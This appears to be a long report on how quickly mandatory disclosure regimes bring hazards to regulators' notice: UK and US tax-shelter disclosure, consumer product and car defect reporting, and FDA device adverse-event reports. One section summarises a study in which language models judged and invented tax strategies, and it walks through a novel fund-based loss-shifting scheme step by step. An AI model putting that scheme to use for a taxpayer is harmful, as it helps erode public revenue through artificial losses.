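About 1,500 people used the scheme anyway. HMRC invited some of them to explain how it worked, but it couldn't make them come and none did. HMRC can demand information before tax returns arrive, but the demand has to be specific, and officials often don't know enough at that stage to write one. They usually have to wait for the returns, which can arrive more than 18 months after HMRC identifies a scheme. So early disclosure brings the public warning forward, but the investigation may start hardly any sooner.

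Some buyers also ignore warnings. Partnership loss schemes create artificial losses to set against other income. The National Audit Office found that the number of tax returns reporting them rose from 337 to 2,169 between 2005 and 2011, although HMRC was already investigating such schemes. Users keep the money during the case and owe the tax plus interest if HMRC wins. HMRC usually wins in court, with 51 of 60 judgments in its favour since April 2010. But in August 2012 it had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, and most were between one and five years old.

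### What the audit's other figures say about delay

Promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes by March 2012. This total shows that HMRC was getting information, but not how early. Annual disclosures fell from 607 in 2005–06 to 131 in 2011–12. Devereux and colleagues point out that the fall could mean promoters were inventing fewer schemes, had stopped disclosing schemes merely as a precaution, or had found ways around the duty to disclose.

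The share of schemes that led to new law is also hard to interpret. Devereux and colleagues compare 1,312 disclosures with 569 schemes that led Parliament to change the law over nearly the same period. HMRC may have challenged the remaining schemes in court or decided that too little tax was at stake, so they weren't necessarily harmless.

In a 2009 evaluation, HMRC estimated that disclosure raised an extra £225 million to £650 million a year. The estimate includes the effect of starting investigations sooner, but it also includes savings in staff time and revenue from schemes that HMRC would never have challenged without disclosure, so it can't be used to calculate how many months sooner HMRC acted. Ministers have said that the regime "closed off" £12.5 billion in avoidance opportunities, but Devereux and colleagues say it isn't clear what that number represents.

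Coverage matters more for the average lag. HMRC's project managers reported that 46% of the tax at risk from avoidance had been identified through DOTAS. Much of the rest was outside the scope of the rules. The 46% covers only avoidance that HMRC had found, so the share of all avoidance identified through DOTAS is probably lower.

Suppose the lag is 1 month for disclosed schemes and 20 months for undisclosed ones. With 46% coverage, the average lag weighted by tax is 11.3 months. If HMRC cut the lag for disclosed schemes to eight days, the average would fall by about 0.3 months. If it raised coverage to 56% instead, the average would fall by 1.9 months. On these numbers, getting more schemes disclosed would shorten the average lag far more than responding faster to those already disclosed.

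Penalties are supposed to make promoters disclose those other schemes when the rules cover them. HMRC opened 365 enquiries into possible failures to disclose between September 2007 and the audit, but found no failure in most of them. It had secured 11 penalties of £5,000 each since 2004. A promoter could avoid a penalty by getting a lawyer's opinion that the scheme didn't need to be disclosed, which counted as a "reasonable excuse". Parliament had raised the maximum penalty to £1 million, but HMRC hadn't yet imposed a penalty under the new limit.

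Later changes address some of these weaknesses. Since 2021 HMRC has been able to give a reference number to a scheme it suspects a promoter should have disclosed, so the scheme may appear on clients' tax returns even if the promoter stays silent. The 2022 power to publish details of suspected schemes also lets HMRC warn the public sooner.

### The American duties

US law also requires advisers and taxpayers to disclose schemes, but generally later. A taxpayer who takes part in a "reportable transaction" attaches a form to the tax return and, in the first year, sends a copy to the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis, the IRS unit that looks for shelters. The IRS therefore receives this disclosure no sooner than the return, but the form identifies which entry to examine.

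A "material adviser", who earns more than a set amount from advising on such a transaction, must disclose it separately. The adviser's duty begins only after a client enters into the transaction, and the form is due by the end of the month after the calendar quarter in which that happens. If a client signs on 1 January, the form is due by 30 April. A UK promoter must disclose a scheme within five days of offering it, even if nobody has bought it.

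The lag also depends on which transactions taxpayers must report. They must report transactions that the IRS has already listed, and any that are "substantially similar". Those reports help the IRS find users and variations, but they can't shorten the delay before the first public notice, because the notice triggers them. The IRS can learn of a new shelter only through the broader categories, which cover deals sold under confidentiality, deals with a refund if the tax benefit fails, and large losses. It can also name a "transaction of interest", which taxpayers must report while the agency decides whether to list it.

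GAO's figures show what came in through these categories.

| Taxpayer disclosures | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed transactions | 6,139 | 1,348 | 1,293 |
| Losses | 88,371 | 50,782 | 88,582 |
| Other | 6,283 | 712 | 292 |
| Total | 100,793 | 52,842 | 90,167 |

In 2009, 98% of the disclosures were for losses that the IRS hadn't listed, and most losses weren't tax avoidance. IRS officials told GAO that disclosures had risen that year because the economy was causing more losses. A disclosure rule based on large losses will therefore generate the most paperwork in a recession, whether or not anyone is selling more tax shelters.

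The IRS couldn't be sure that it had received all the forms either. Its examiners had found taxpayers who attached the form to their return but never sent the copy to the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis. GAO also looked at 668 businesses that reported on their 2007 tax returns that they had filed a material adviser's form or needed to. Only about 5% appeared in the IRS database. The IRS thought that many of the businesses had answered wrongly because they confused section 6111 of the tax code, which covers advisers, with section 6011, which covers taxpayers, so it rewrote the question on the return.

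The IRS received more than 325,000 taxpayer forms for 2006 to 2009 and reviewed only about 10% for completeness. It wrote to 177 taxpayers whose forms seemed incomplete, but later decided that 111 either had nothing to disclose or had filled in the form properly. Early disclosure saves little time if staff don't read the forms or can't tell whether anything is missing.

GAO's clearest evidence about delay comes from IRS requests for lists of investors. Material advisers must hand over a list within 20 business days of a request or face a penalty, and the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis received all 11 of the lists it requested in 2008 and 2009 on time. Other promoters face no such penalty. In 54 investigations of these promoters, IRS agents told GAO that they had received 13 lists within 20 business days and another 22 after an average of seven months, while 19 had not arrived. GAO warns that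 these cases aren't a representative sample. The deadline and penalty probably help, but promoters who qualify as material advisers may also already be more cooperative.

US penalties for not disclosing were far higher than UK penalties. Most penalised taxpayers had to pay $100,000 or $200,000, and most penalties on advisers were over $1 million. Congress lowered the penalties on taxpayers in 2010 because many small businesses were being charged more than they had gained from the undisclosed transaction.

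Listing has also become slower. Blank noted in 2009 that the IRS could list a shelter quickly because it didn't wait for public comment, but since 2022 courts have struck down several listings for skipping that step.

### Why too many reports slow things down

Blank argues that the US rules encourage over-reporting by both cautious and aggressive taxpayers. Cautious taxpayers face a vague rule and a large penalty for missing something, so they report ordinary transactions to be safe. Aggressive taxpayers meet the duty by reporting an abusive transaction alongside many harmless ones, and may hope that the IRS won't notice the abusive one. In 2007 an official at the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis said that the number of disclosures had risen by more than 7,300% since 2004.

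The incentive for the cautious taxpayer is easy to write down. Let c be the cost of filing a report, F the penalty for wrongly staying silent, and p the chance that silence leads to the penalty. Filing is cheaper whenever

pF > c, or p > c/F.

If filing a report costs $1,000 and the penalty for not filing is $200,000, it pays to report any transaction with more than a 0.5% chance of being penalised. If the report costs £1,000 and the penalty is £5,000, the threshold is 20%. The larger penalty leads to reports of more abusive schemes, but also of many harmless transactions.

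The economist Előd Takáts studied this problem in banks, which have to report suspected money laundering. In his "crying wolf" model, the government depends on a bank's reports to decide what to investigate, and fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal. Because the bank can never be certain that a transaction is innocent, it reports everything if the fine is high enough, and the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

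Over-reporting can also lengthen the notice lag directly. Suppose an office can review 100 disclosures a month and receives 200 at once, 10 of them abusive. If staff review them in random order, an abusive scheme waits one month on average. If 1,800 harmless disclosures arrive as well, the average wait rises to 10 months. The harmless filings add nine months to the report-to-finding interval, even though promoters disclosed the abusive schemes just as promptly.

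Real tax offices can do better than reviewing disclosures in random order, and Blank proposes several ways to make sorting easier. When the IRS lists a shelter, it could publish an "angel list" of similar but harmless transactions and penalise anyone who reports these without permission. It could also ask companies for the descriptions of a deal that they wrote for their own directors or shareholders, which may reveal more about why they are doing the deal than descriptions written for the tax authority.

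The UK seems to have had less trouble with over-reporting. Devereux and colleagues note that HMRC, unlike the IRS, hadn't complained about it. The 131 schemes disclosed in 2011–12 can't be compared with the 90,167 US forms, because one scheme can have many users. A closer comparison is the roughly 10,000 times a year that UK taxpayers reported a scheme number. That is still far fewer, though the US also has several times as many taxpayers. The hallmarks and the small penalties may help keep the UK numbers down. But HMRC's difficulty with determined promoters suggests that low penalties also have a drawback.

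The EU's DAC6 directive, adopted in 2018, requires disclosure of cross-border tax arrangements that match certain hallmarks. Advisers generally have 30 days to report an arrangement, and EU tax authorities share the reports with each other. Some hallmarks apply even if saving tax isn't a main benefit of the arrangement, which makes it harder for a promoter to avoid reporting by claiming a commercial purpose. But these hallmarks also cover more ordinary business deals, so over-reporting is more likely than under the UK test.

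### Searching for schemes with AI

A tax authority could avoid depending on promoters if it found gaps in the law on its own. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether large language models could help. For each of 36 known US tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list, they wrote out the relevant law, the taxpayer's starting position and goals, the steps, and why the steps arguably work. This took a tax expert at least nine hours per strategy.

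Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether models could spot tax strategies that don't work. They replaced one step in each of 36 strategies so that the strategy would definitely fail, then asked whether it was still "viable", meaning at least arguable under the law. An expert would have said no every time. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12 of the strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. When asked whether the strategies were legally correct, these three models rejected all 36. But the researchers had kept rewriting the altered steps until the models rejected them all, so this second result is little evidence of how the models would do on new material.

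In another test, two older models had to invent a tax strategy given only the law, the starting position and the goals. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier example in their search of court decisions and IRS documents. The strategy uses a shared investment fund that holds two investments, one of which gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing investment at a loss of $100. The taxpayer can claim $90 of that loss. The other investors then put in more money until the taxpayer owns only 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning investment for a gain of $100, and the taxpayer has to report only $10. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has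 an $80 loss to set against other income.

If an authority found a strategy like this before any promoter did, Congress could close the gap before anyone lost or gained money from it, and there would be no notice lag. But the test was easier than a real search because the models received a known shelter's goals and the exact passages of law it had used. An official looking for unknown shelters would face hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law without knowing which passages to combine. The 36 strategies also exclude those that depend on an asset's value, which can't be found by reading the law. In a related project by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, simulated taxpayers look for profitable sequences of actions in tax law that has been translated into computer code, but the translation is expensive.

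The models also had difficulty distinguishing good strategies from bad ones. When they graded complete strategies, the rank correlations between their scores and the expert's were only between 0.30 and 0.48 for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). A tool that produced thousands of strategies without identifying which ones worked would give tax officials the same problem as over-reporting. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at both inventing and judging strategies.

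Promoters can use the same models, and they need to find only one gap that sells. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to use AI to design new shelters.

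## Reporting consumer products and cars when a firm learns of a hazard

US law makes firms report a consumer product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once they have information that suggests a hazard. The duty depends on information because a vacuum cleaner maker, for example, doesn't usually know at launch that a switch will catch fire, whereas a promoter can describe a tax scheme on the day it goes on sale. How soon the CPSC learns of a hazard depends on when a firm is considered to know about it and what the firm gains by keeping quiet.

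### What section 15(b) requires

The duty comes from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. It applies when a firm's information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product:

- has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death
- breaks a CPSC safety rule or ban

A compliance officer has to apply this test to complaints, warranty returns, quality-control results, engineers' tests and lawsuits. According to CPSC guidance, the duty can apply before anyone gets hurt. Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal (2026), in *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*, note that a firm must report an unreasonable risk of serious injury even if it can't find a defect. Serious injuries include fractures, concussions, cuts that need stitches and anything that keeps someone off work or school for more than a day.

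No fixed number of complaints triggers the duty to report. A firm that has sold 50,000 heaters and received four complaints of smoke has to judge whether four is enough. The CPSC advises firms, "when in doubt, report", and closes many reports without asking for corrective action.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), the CPSC treats a firm as knowing whatever an employee has learned, if that employee could understand its significance. The information should normally reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within five days, not counting weekends and holidays.

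Suppose an engineer reads a complaint about smoke on Monday 2 March 2026. The complaint should reach the compliance officer by Monday 9 March. If the officer can't tell whether the firm has to report, the firm can investigate for 10 working days, until Monday 23 March. If it then concludes that it has to report, the report is due within 24 hours, on Tuesday 24 March, 22 days after the engineer read the complaint. If the firm finds a fire hazard on the third day of its investigation, the 24 hours start then.

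Retailers have their own duty to report and can't assume that the manufacturer has done so. *Safe At Home 2024* (Murray, 2024) describes how BJ's Wholesale Club sold 1,778 portable air conditioners in 2011 and 2012. In August 2016 one of them was involved in a house fire, and a woman later died. BJ's knew about the fire by March 2017 but didn't warn its customers until March 2021, and even then it didn't tell the CPSC. The air conditioners were recalled that December, and BJ's later paid a $9 million penalty.

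A retailer does not have to report a hazard if it knows another firm has already given the CPSC the facts. But confidentiality rules generally stop the CPSC from confirming this, so the retailer must ask the other firms or risk filing a duplicate report.

### How late the penalised firms were

*Hazardous Waits* (Lincoln, 2008), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, examined every late-reporting settlement that the CPSC published in the Federal Register from 2002 to 2007. The settlements covered 46 products. On average, the firms took 993 days to report a hazard after learning of it, and the CPSC took another 209 days to announce a recall.

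Graco's report on its infant swing was one of the slowest. Babies could fall out of the swing or get caught by the neck or chest. Graco received 181 reports of falls and 22 of trapped infants, and there were reports of six deaths. The company changed the design twice to try to fix the problem, but it didn't tell the CPSC until 2000, 11 years after it discovered the hazard and only after the agency's staff had contacted it.

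In calculating the averages, Lincoln counted the swing's delay as 2,954 days, or about 8 years. Many settlements give only the year or month of an event, and Lincoln always used the shortest delay the dates allowed, so the true averages for these products are probably higher than 993 and 209 days.

Some settlements also lacked usable dates, so the firms' average of 993 days covers only 42 of the 46 products, and the CPSC's average of 209 days covers 39. Ten of the 46 products were Graco's. The medians are lower, at about 749 days for the firms and 116 for the CPSC. Six products account for more than half of the CPSC's total delay, and without them its average would be 110 days.

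These figures don't represent all firms, because penalty cases overstate the average delay. Public Citizen's *U.S. Consumer Protection Officials Delay Months to Notify Public* (2008) acknowledges that the CPSC publishes only settlements with penalties, so the public can't see the dates for other recalls. In the news story *Group says delayed recalls a public hazard*, an executive of the National Association of Manufacturers objected that the 46 cases were about 2% of the products recalled since 2002. Public Citizen's president replied that her group had focused on the most egregious cases.

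If firms reported within 14 days in the other 98% of recalls, the average delay for all firms would be about 34 days. If those firms were nearly as slow as the penalised ones, it would be close to 993 days. We can't tell from the settlements which figure is closer to the truth. The average of 282 days that Astvansh and colleagues found for cars is a better guide to ordinary behaviour in that industry, because it covers recalls in general.

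The manufacturers' executive also said that the CPSC announces most recalls within 30 days of a report. That can be true even though the CPSC took 209 days in the penalised cases, because a firm that reports late may also submit an incomplete report. Century, a Graco brand, left out important information about injuries and engineering changes when it reported a faulty baby carrier, and the recall took at least another 652 days. The CPSC could also be slow when it received a fuller report. It asked Polaris in December 2000 about all-terrain vehicles that sprayed hot oil, received a report in February 2001, and told the public in April 2003.

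All of this is also old. The recalls took place between 1997 and 2006, before Congress raised the penalties for late reporting.

### How many more people buy the product

Suppose a firm sells 10,000 units a month and learns of a hazard on day 0. If it takes 993 days to report and the CPSC takes another 209 to notify the public, notice comes on day 1,202, after the firm has sold about 395,000 more units. If the firm reports after 14 days (10 working days), notice comes on day 223, after about 73,000 more units. The prompt report prevents the sale of about 322,000 units.

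Exposure grows with the square of the delay, so it falls even further, by 97%, from about 237 million unit-days to 8 million. Speeding up the CPSC would help much less in this case. If the firm still took 993 days and the agency halved its own 209 days, the firm would sell about 361,000 units before notice.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. With the medians, the delay is about 865 days and the firm sells 284,000 units before notice, compared with 43,000 if it reports after 14 days. Even if an early, less complete report doubled the CPSC's time to 418 days, the firm would sell about 142,000 units before notice, well under half of 395,000.

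### When delay pays

A firm that reports a hazard will probably have to stop selling the product and pay for a recall. Let g be what the firm gains from each day of silence, D the number of days it delays, p the chance that the CPSC catches and penalises it, and F the penalty. Delay pays when

gD > pF, or D > pF/g.

The gain g is the profit on units sold that day plus any saving on the recall, minus the extra injury claims. Lincoln notes that delay can make a recall cheaper because fewer of the products are still in use when it happens. If one unit in 10,000 leads to a claim of $100,000, claims cost the firm an average of $10 per unit sold, which may be more than its profit on each unit. But many injured people never sue, and claims come later than profits.

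CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) caps the penalty at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The next adjustment is due on 1 December 2026. Each unit of a product counts as a separate violation, according to an online copy of the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, so a firm reaches the $17.15 million cap at 143 units. The maximum is therefore the same for a firm that has sold 200 units as for one that has sold two million.

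The chance of a penalty is harder to estimate. Murray counts 12 late-reporting settlements in eight years: five in 2023, three in 2022 and four in the previous six years combined. If there were about 250 recalls a year and firms reported late in a tenth of them, there would have been about 200 late reports over those eight years, and p would be about 6%.

The table shows how long a firm that sells 10,000 units a month would have to delay reporting before its gain exceeded the expected penalty, if the CPSC always imposed the maximum.

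| Chance of a penalty | Gain of $10 per unit sold | Gain of $50 per unit sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 313 days | 63 days |
| 30% | 1,565 days | 313 days |
| 100% | 5,216 days | 1,043 days |

A firm can therefore profit from a long delay but not from a short one. A firm that misses the deadline by a month may already face the maximum penalty, and waiting another year can't raise that maximum. The inequality treats p as fixed, though in practice more injuries probably make the CPSC more likely to notice. Even so, once the penalty stops growing, a late firm has little reason to report.

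Real penalties are small compared with the number of units involved.

| Case | Penalty | Units | Penalty per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shimano bicycle cranksets | $11.5 million | 680,000 | $17 |
| Fitbit Ionic watches | About $12 million | About 1 million in the US | $12 |
| Gree dehumidifiers, civil penalty | $15.45 million | Over 2 million | Under $8 |
| Gree dehumidifiers, total after criminal case | $91 million | Over 2 million | Under $46 |
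| BJ's air conditioners | $9 million | 1,778 | $5,062 |

Shimano received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 about cranksets that came apart during rides, according to Henry and colleagues. Dozens of riders reported serious injuries. The company changed the design or manufacturing nine times but reported nothing until it recalled the cranksets in September 2023. Counting from the end of 2013, the penalty was about $3,200 for each day of delay, or $17 per crankset in total. Shimano still gained financially if the delay was worth more than that, which it could easily have been, since replacing a crankset means paying for the part and usually a mechanic.

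Fitbit recalled its Ionic watch in 2022 because the battery could overheat and burn the wearer, and it offered buyers a $299 refund. Its penalty for reporting the hazard late was about $12 million, equal to roughly 40,000 refunds, or 4% of buyers. If the delay led that many buyers not to claim, perhaps because they had already thrown the watch away, Fitbit saved as much in refunds as it paid in the penalty, not counting its profit on watches sold in the meantime.

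Gree is the case where delay clearly cost the company more than it gained. The Justice Department's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers* describes how employees, including senior executives, learned in September 2012 that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire. They waited about six months to report the fires to the CPSC and about nine to report the defects. If Gree's sales were steady, it sold about 800 dehumidifiers a day. It would have had to gain about $70 per dehumidifier from the delay to cover the civil penalty, and more than $400 to cover the $91 million.

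Gree couldn't have predicted that in 2012, because prosecutors had never brought a criminal case against a company under this law. They also charged two executives of its US subsidiary. In June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. The prison sentences may be a stronger deterrent than fines, which a company can treat as a business cost, but they came almost 13 years after the executives learned of the fires.

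The penalties in these cases fell on firms that were caught. A firm deciding whether to report has to multiply the penalty by p, the probability of being caught, so its expected cost is lower. The BJ's case shows that the present ceiling can still deter a firm with few units to sell, since the penalty came to $5,062 per air conditioner, far more than the profit on one.

Congress has already raised the maximum penalty once. It was about $1.8 million when Lincoln wrote, and the new limits took effect in August 2009. The Murray cases from 2023 include two firms that took more than a year to report hazards: Generac, whose generators could crush or sever fingers, and Whirlpool, whose cooktops turned themselves on. Those delays are shorter than 993 days, but two penalty cases are too few to conclude that firms in general now report faster.

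The *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from August 2026, would raise the penalty to $250,000 per violation and remove the ceiling on the total for a related series of violations. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) supports a change because it sees the present ceiling as a cost of doing business for a large company. Without a ceiling, Shimano's maximum penalty could have been $170 billion, so the actual penalty would depend almost entirely on how much the CPSC sought. The agency already considers the effect on small businesses, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026). Larger penalties would give firms a reason to report sooner, but cautious firms might also report many harmless faults, as taxpayers reported many harmless transactions under US tax shelter rules.

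### Cars and the GM ignition switch

The reporting period for car makers starts later, when they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. They then have five working days to notify NHTSA. A maker can therefore spend months studying a problem before the five days begin, although NHTSA can penalise one that should have decided sooner. This is how the average time between awareness and notification can be 282 days despite the five-day deadline.

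Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after treads separated from Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, and more than 200 people died. Ford had replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries before the US recall, but US law didn't require it to tell NHTSA. The Act made companies report foreign recalls. It also led to "early warning" rules, under which larger car makers have sent NHTSA data every quarter since 2003. The makers list claims and notices about deaths and injuries, and count warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and field reports by model, year and component. They have to send this data whether or not they think anything is wrong.

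General Motors (GM) sent this data for years while it sold cars with a dangerous ignition switch. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, Saturn Ion and several other models turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew by 2005 that this could make the car stall, but the company treated stalling as an inconvenience and told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall eventually covered about 2.6 million of them. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

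NHTSA came close to finding the defect in 2007. The head of its defect assessment division recommended investigating airbags that hadn't opened in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A NHTSA panel turned the proposal down because these cars didn't stand out from similar models. NHTSA looked at the airbags again in 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

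NHTSA already had a report that explained the link, but its staff didn't make the connection. A Wisconsin state trooper wrote it after investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers. He noted that the ignition had moved out of "run", mentioned GM's advice to dealers, and suggested that the switch position had kept the airbags from opening.

Counting records by component made the link between stalls and airbag failures harder to see. Suppose one car has 300 stalls and 30 airbag failures on file, and a similar model has 290 and 28. These totals look normal even if the ignition was off in 25 of the first car's airbag failures and only one of the second's. An analyst would find that difference by reading the crash reports, not by comparing quarterly totals. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that NHTSA used weak statistical methods on its early warning data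 and that manufacturers had a lot of freedom in choosing categories for their records.

GM's own investigators had trouble too. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so people who compared older and newer cars couldn't see why the newer ones had fewer failures. An expert working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt found the change in 2013 by comparing the parts.

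NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, or about $13 per recalled car. GM paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case. Congress has since raised the maximum and authorised rewards for car-industry insiders who report defects.

### The CPSC's capacity in 2025 and 2026

The CPSC has fewer people to read reports and look for late ones. Consumer Reports found that the agency's full-time staff fell from 546 in 2024 to an estimated 459 in 2026, according to WTVF's *Consumer Reports investigation finds federal product safety agency shrinking*. If p fell in proportion, from 30% to about 25%, the firm with a $10 gain per unit would profit from silence after 1,316 days instead of 1,565. A smaller staff may also take longer to evaluate the reports it receives.

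The administration has proposed moving the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety* puts the proposed budget at $135 million, down from $151 million in fiscal year 2025. The Consumer Federation of America notes that the administration proposed the same move and budget again for fiscal year 2027.

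The Commission also shrank to one member, acting chairman Peter Feldman, after President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025 and another left that summer. Two new commissioners joined in 2026 and restored the quorum, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026).

The CPSC rejects the claim that it has become less effective. Despite a smaller staff, it reports a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, up 32% from the year before. That total doesn't show how long the products had been on sale. The agency has concentrated on imports from China that violate US rules, and a test can often establish a violation faster than engineers can explain an unexpected fire. The total could therefore rise even if investigations of hidden defects became slower. The dates of first sale, firm reports and public notices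 would show whether those investigations have slowed, but the law limits what the CPSC may publish about the reports it receives.

The agency plans to rely less on firms. It already collects injury records from about 100 hospital emergency departments, and it wants to add hospitals, draw on electronic health records and use AI to detect hazards sooner. Mondaq's *Democratic Lawmakers Urge CPSC To Halt NEISS Modernization Efforts* reports that the agency expects the new system to be fully working in 2027. Hospital records can reveal a hazard that a firm has missed or concealed, if staff note the product and someone at the CPSC sees the pattern.

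In September 2026 Democratic lawmakers asked the CPSC to suspend the project. They allege that the CPSC is pressing hospitals to send patients' names, addresses and diagnoses to a private contractor, and that the request covers thousands of conditions, many of them unrelated to consumer products. They warn that people may avoid emergency rooms, or tell doctors less, if they fear the government will see their records. The CPSC would then lose some of the injury reports it is trying to collect.

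## Reporting each adverse event from a medical device

Makers of medical devices sold in the US have to report individual deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. A company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, has to report the first death even if it doubts that the pump has a fault, whereas a heater company can consider whether four complaints of smoke add up to a hazard before reporting. The FDA publishes most device reports, so researchers can measure how late they are, which they can't do with reports to the CPSC.

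### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury after it receives information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to the harm, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is 5 working days if the event requires action to prevent a substantial risk to public health, or if the FDA has asked the manufacturer for faster reports.

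Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a manufacturer becomes aware of an event it must report within 30 days as soon as any employee does, including a repair technician or a sales representative. The 30 days therefore include any time the news takes to reach the compliance department. A hospital becomes aware when its medical staff do.

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have a narrower duty than manufacturers, and doctors' offices have none, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. It doesn't have to report malfunctions. Manufacturers have had to report since December 1984, and Congress added hospitals in 1990.

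Suppose a pump delivers too much of a drug on Monday 1 June 2026 and seriously injures a patient. The hospital has until 15 June to tell the manufacturer. If the manufacturer first hears of the injury that day, it has until 15 July to tell the FDA, so the report can arrive 44 days after the injury without anyone breaking a rule.

The FDA puts the reports in a public database, Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers file more than 95% of them, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Health facilities file about 0.5%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. Manufacturers still depend on hospital staff to tell them about adverse events, and often nobody does. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*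 pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. These figures are rough because results varied widely between surveys.

About two-thirds of manufacturers' reports concern malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths. According to the National Academies' *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006), these reports can still be useful because a malfunction that hurt nobody can expose a problem in how a firm makes a device or how a hospital maintains it. If someone acts on such a report, the regulator can learn of a fault before it causes harm.

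### How late the reports are

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered all 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE between 1 September 2019 and 31 December 2022.

| Time from awareness to report | Reports | Share |
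| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That figure includes 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. By the manufacturers' own dates, 600,497 reports were late, which is 13.5% of all reports, or 16% of those with usable dates. If every report without a usable date was also late, the share of all reports would be 29%.

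Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Death reports were definitely late less often (7.4%) than reports of injuries (12.8%) or malfunctions (14.0%). But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. The study counts any report made within 30 days as on time, even an urgent one that was due in 5 working days and took 25 days.

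Three companies filed 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Just 13 devices accounted for 50.4%. Medical Device Network gives the average late rate per manufacturer as 23.4%, well above the 16% for all dated reports, so manufacturers with few reports must have tended to file a larger share of them late. Everhart and colleagues suggest that the FDA or an outside body could regularly publish a list of the worst offenders. This would probably put pressure on the three big companies, but a small firm with six late reports might never appear on the list.

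Some of the delay may come from firms reviewing their records too late. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Becton Dickinson explained its late reports by citing a retrospective review of 2 million service records, linked to an inspection in March 2020. If a technician had noted a reportable malfunction in one of those records, the 30-day reporting period had arguably started when the note was made. Everhart and colleagues couldn't tell whether firms were hiding events or checking them, but the deadline applies in both cases.

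Late reports also tend to arrive in large batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for roughly 42,000 of the late reports, or 7%. Its manufacturer steadily sent other reports on time throughout the period, but all the late ones reached the FDA in the month the company recalled the device, too late to give much warning.

The study measures only the time between a manufacturer learning of an event and reporting it. It has no launch or recall dates, so it can't show how long harmful devices stayed on sale or whether late reports kept them there. It also leaves out unreported events and relies on manufacturers to give honest dates for when they learned of the others.

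The overall share of late reports is a poor guide to how long an investigation is delayed. Suppose a device causes 10 reportable events a month and the FDA would investigate after 20 reports. With prompt reporting, the twentieth report arrives after two months. If the firm holds back 15% of its reports for a year, the FDA receives 8.5 a month and reaches 20 only 11 days later. If the firm holds back all of them for a year, the investigation starts a year late. An average of 13.5% could mean that firms hold back a small share of reports on thousands of devices, or all the reports on a few. The concentration of late reports in 13 devices suggests that some devices fit the second pattern.

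### From approval to recall

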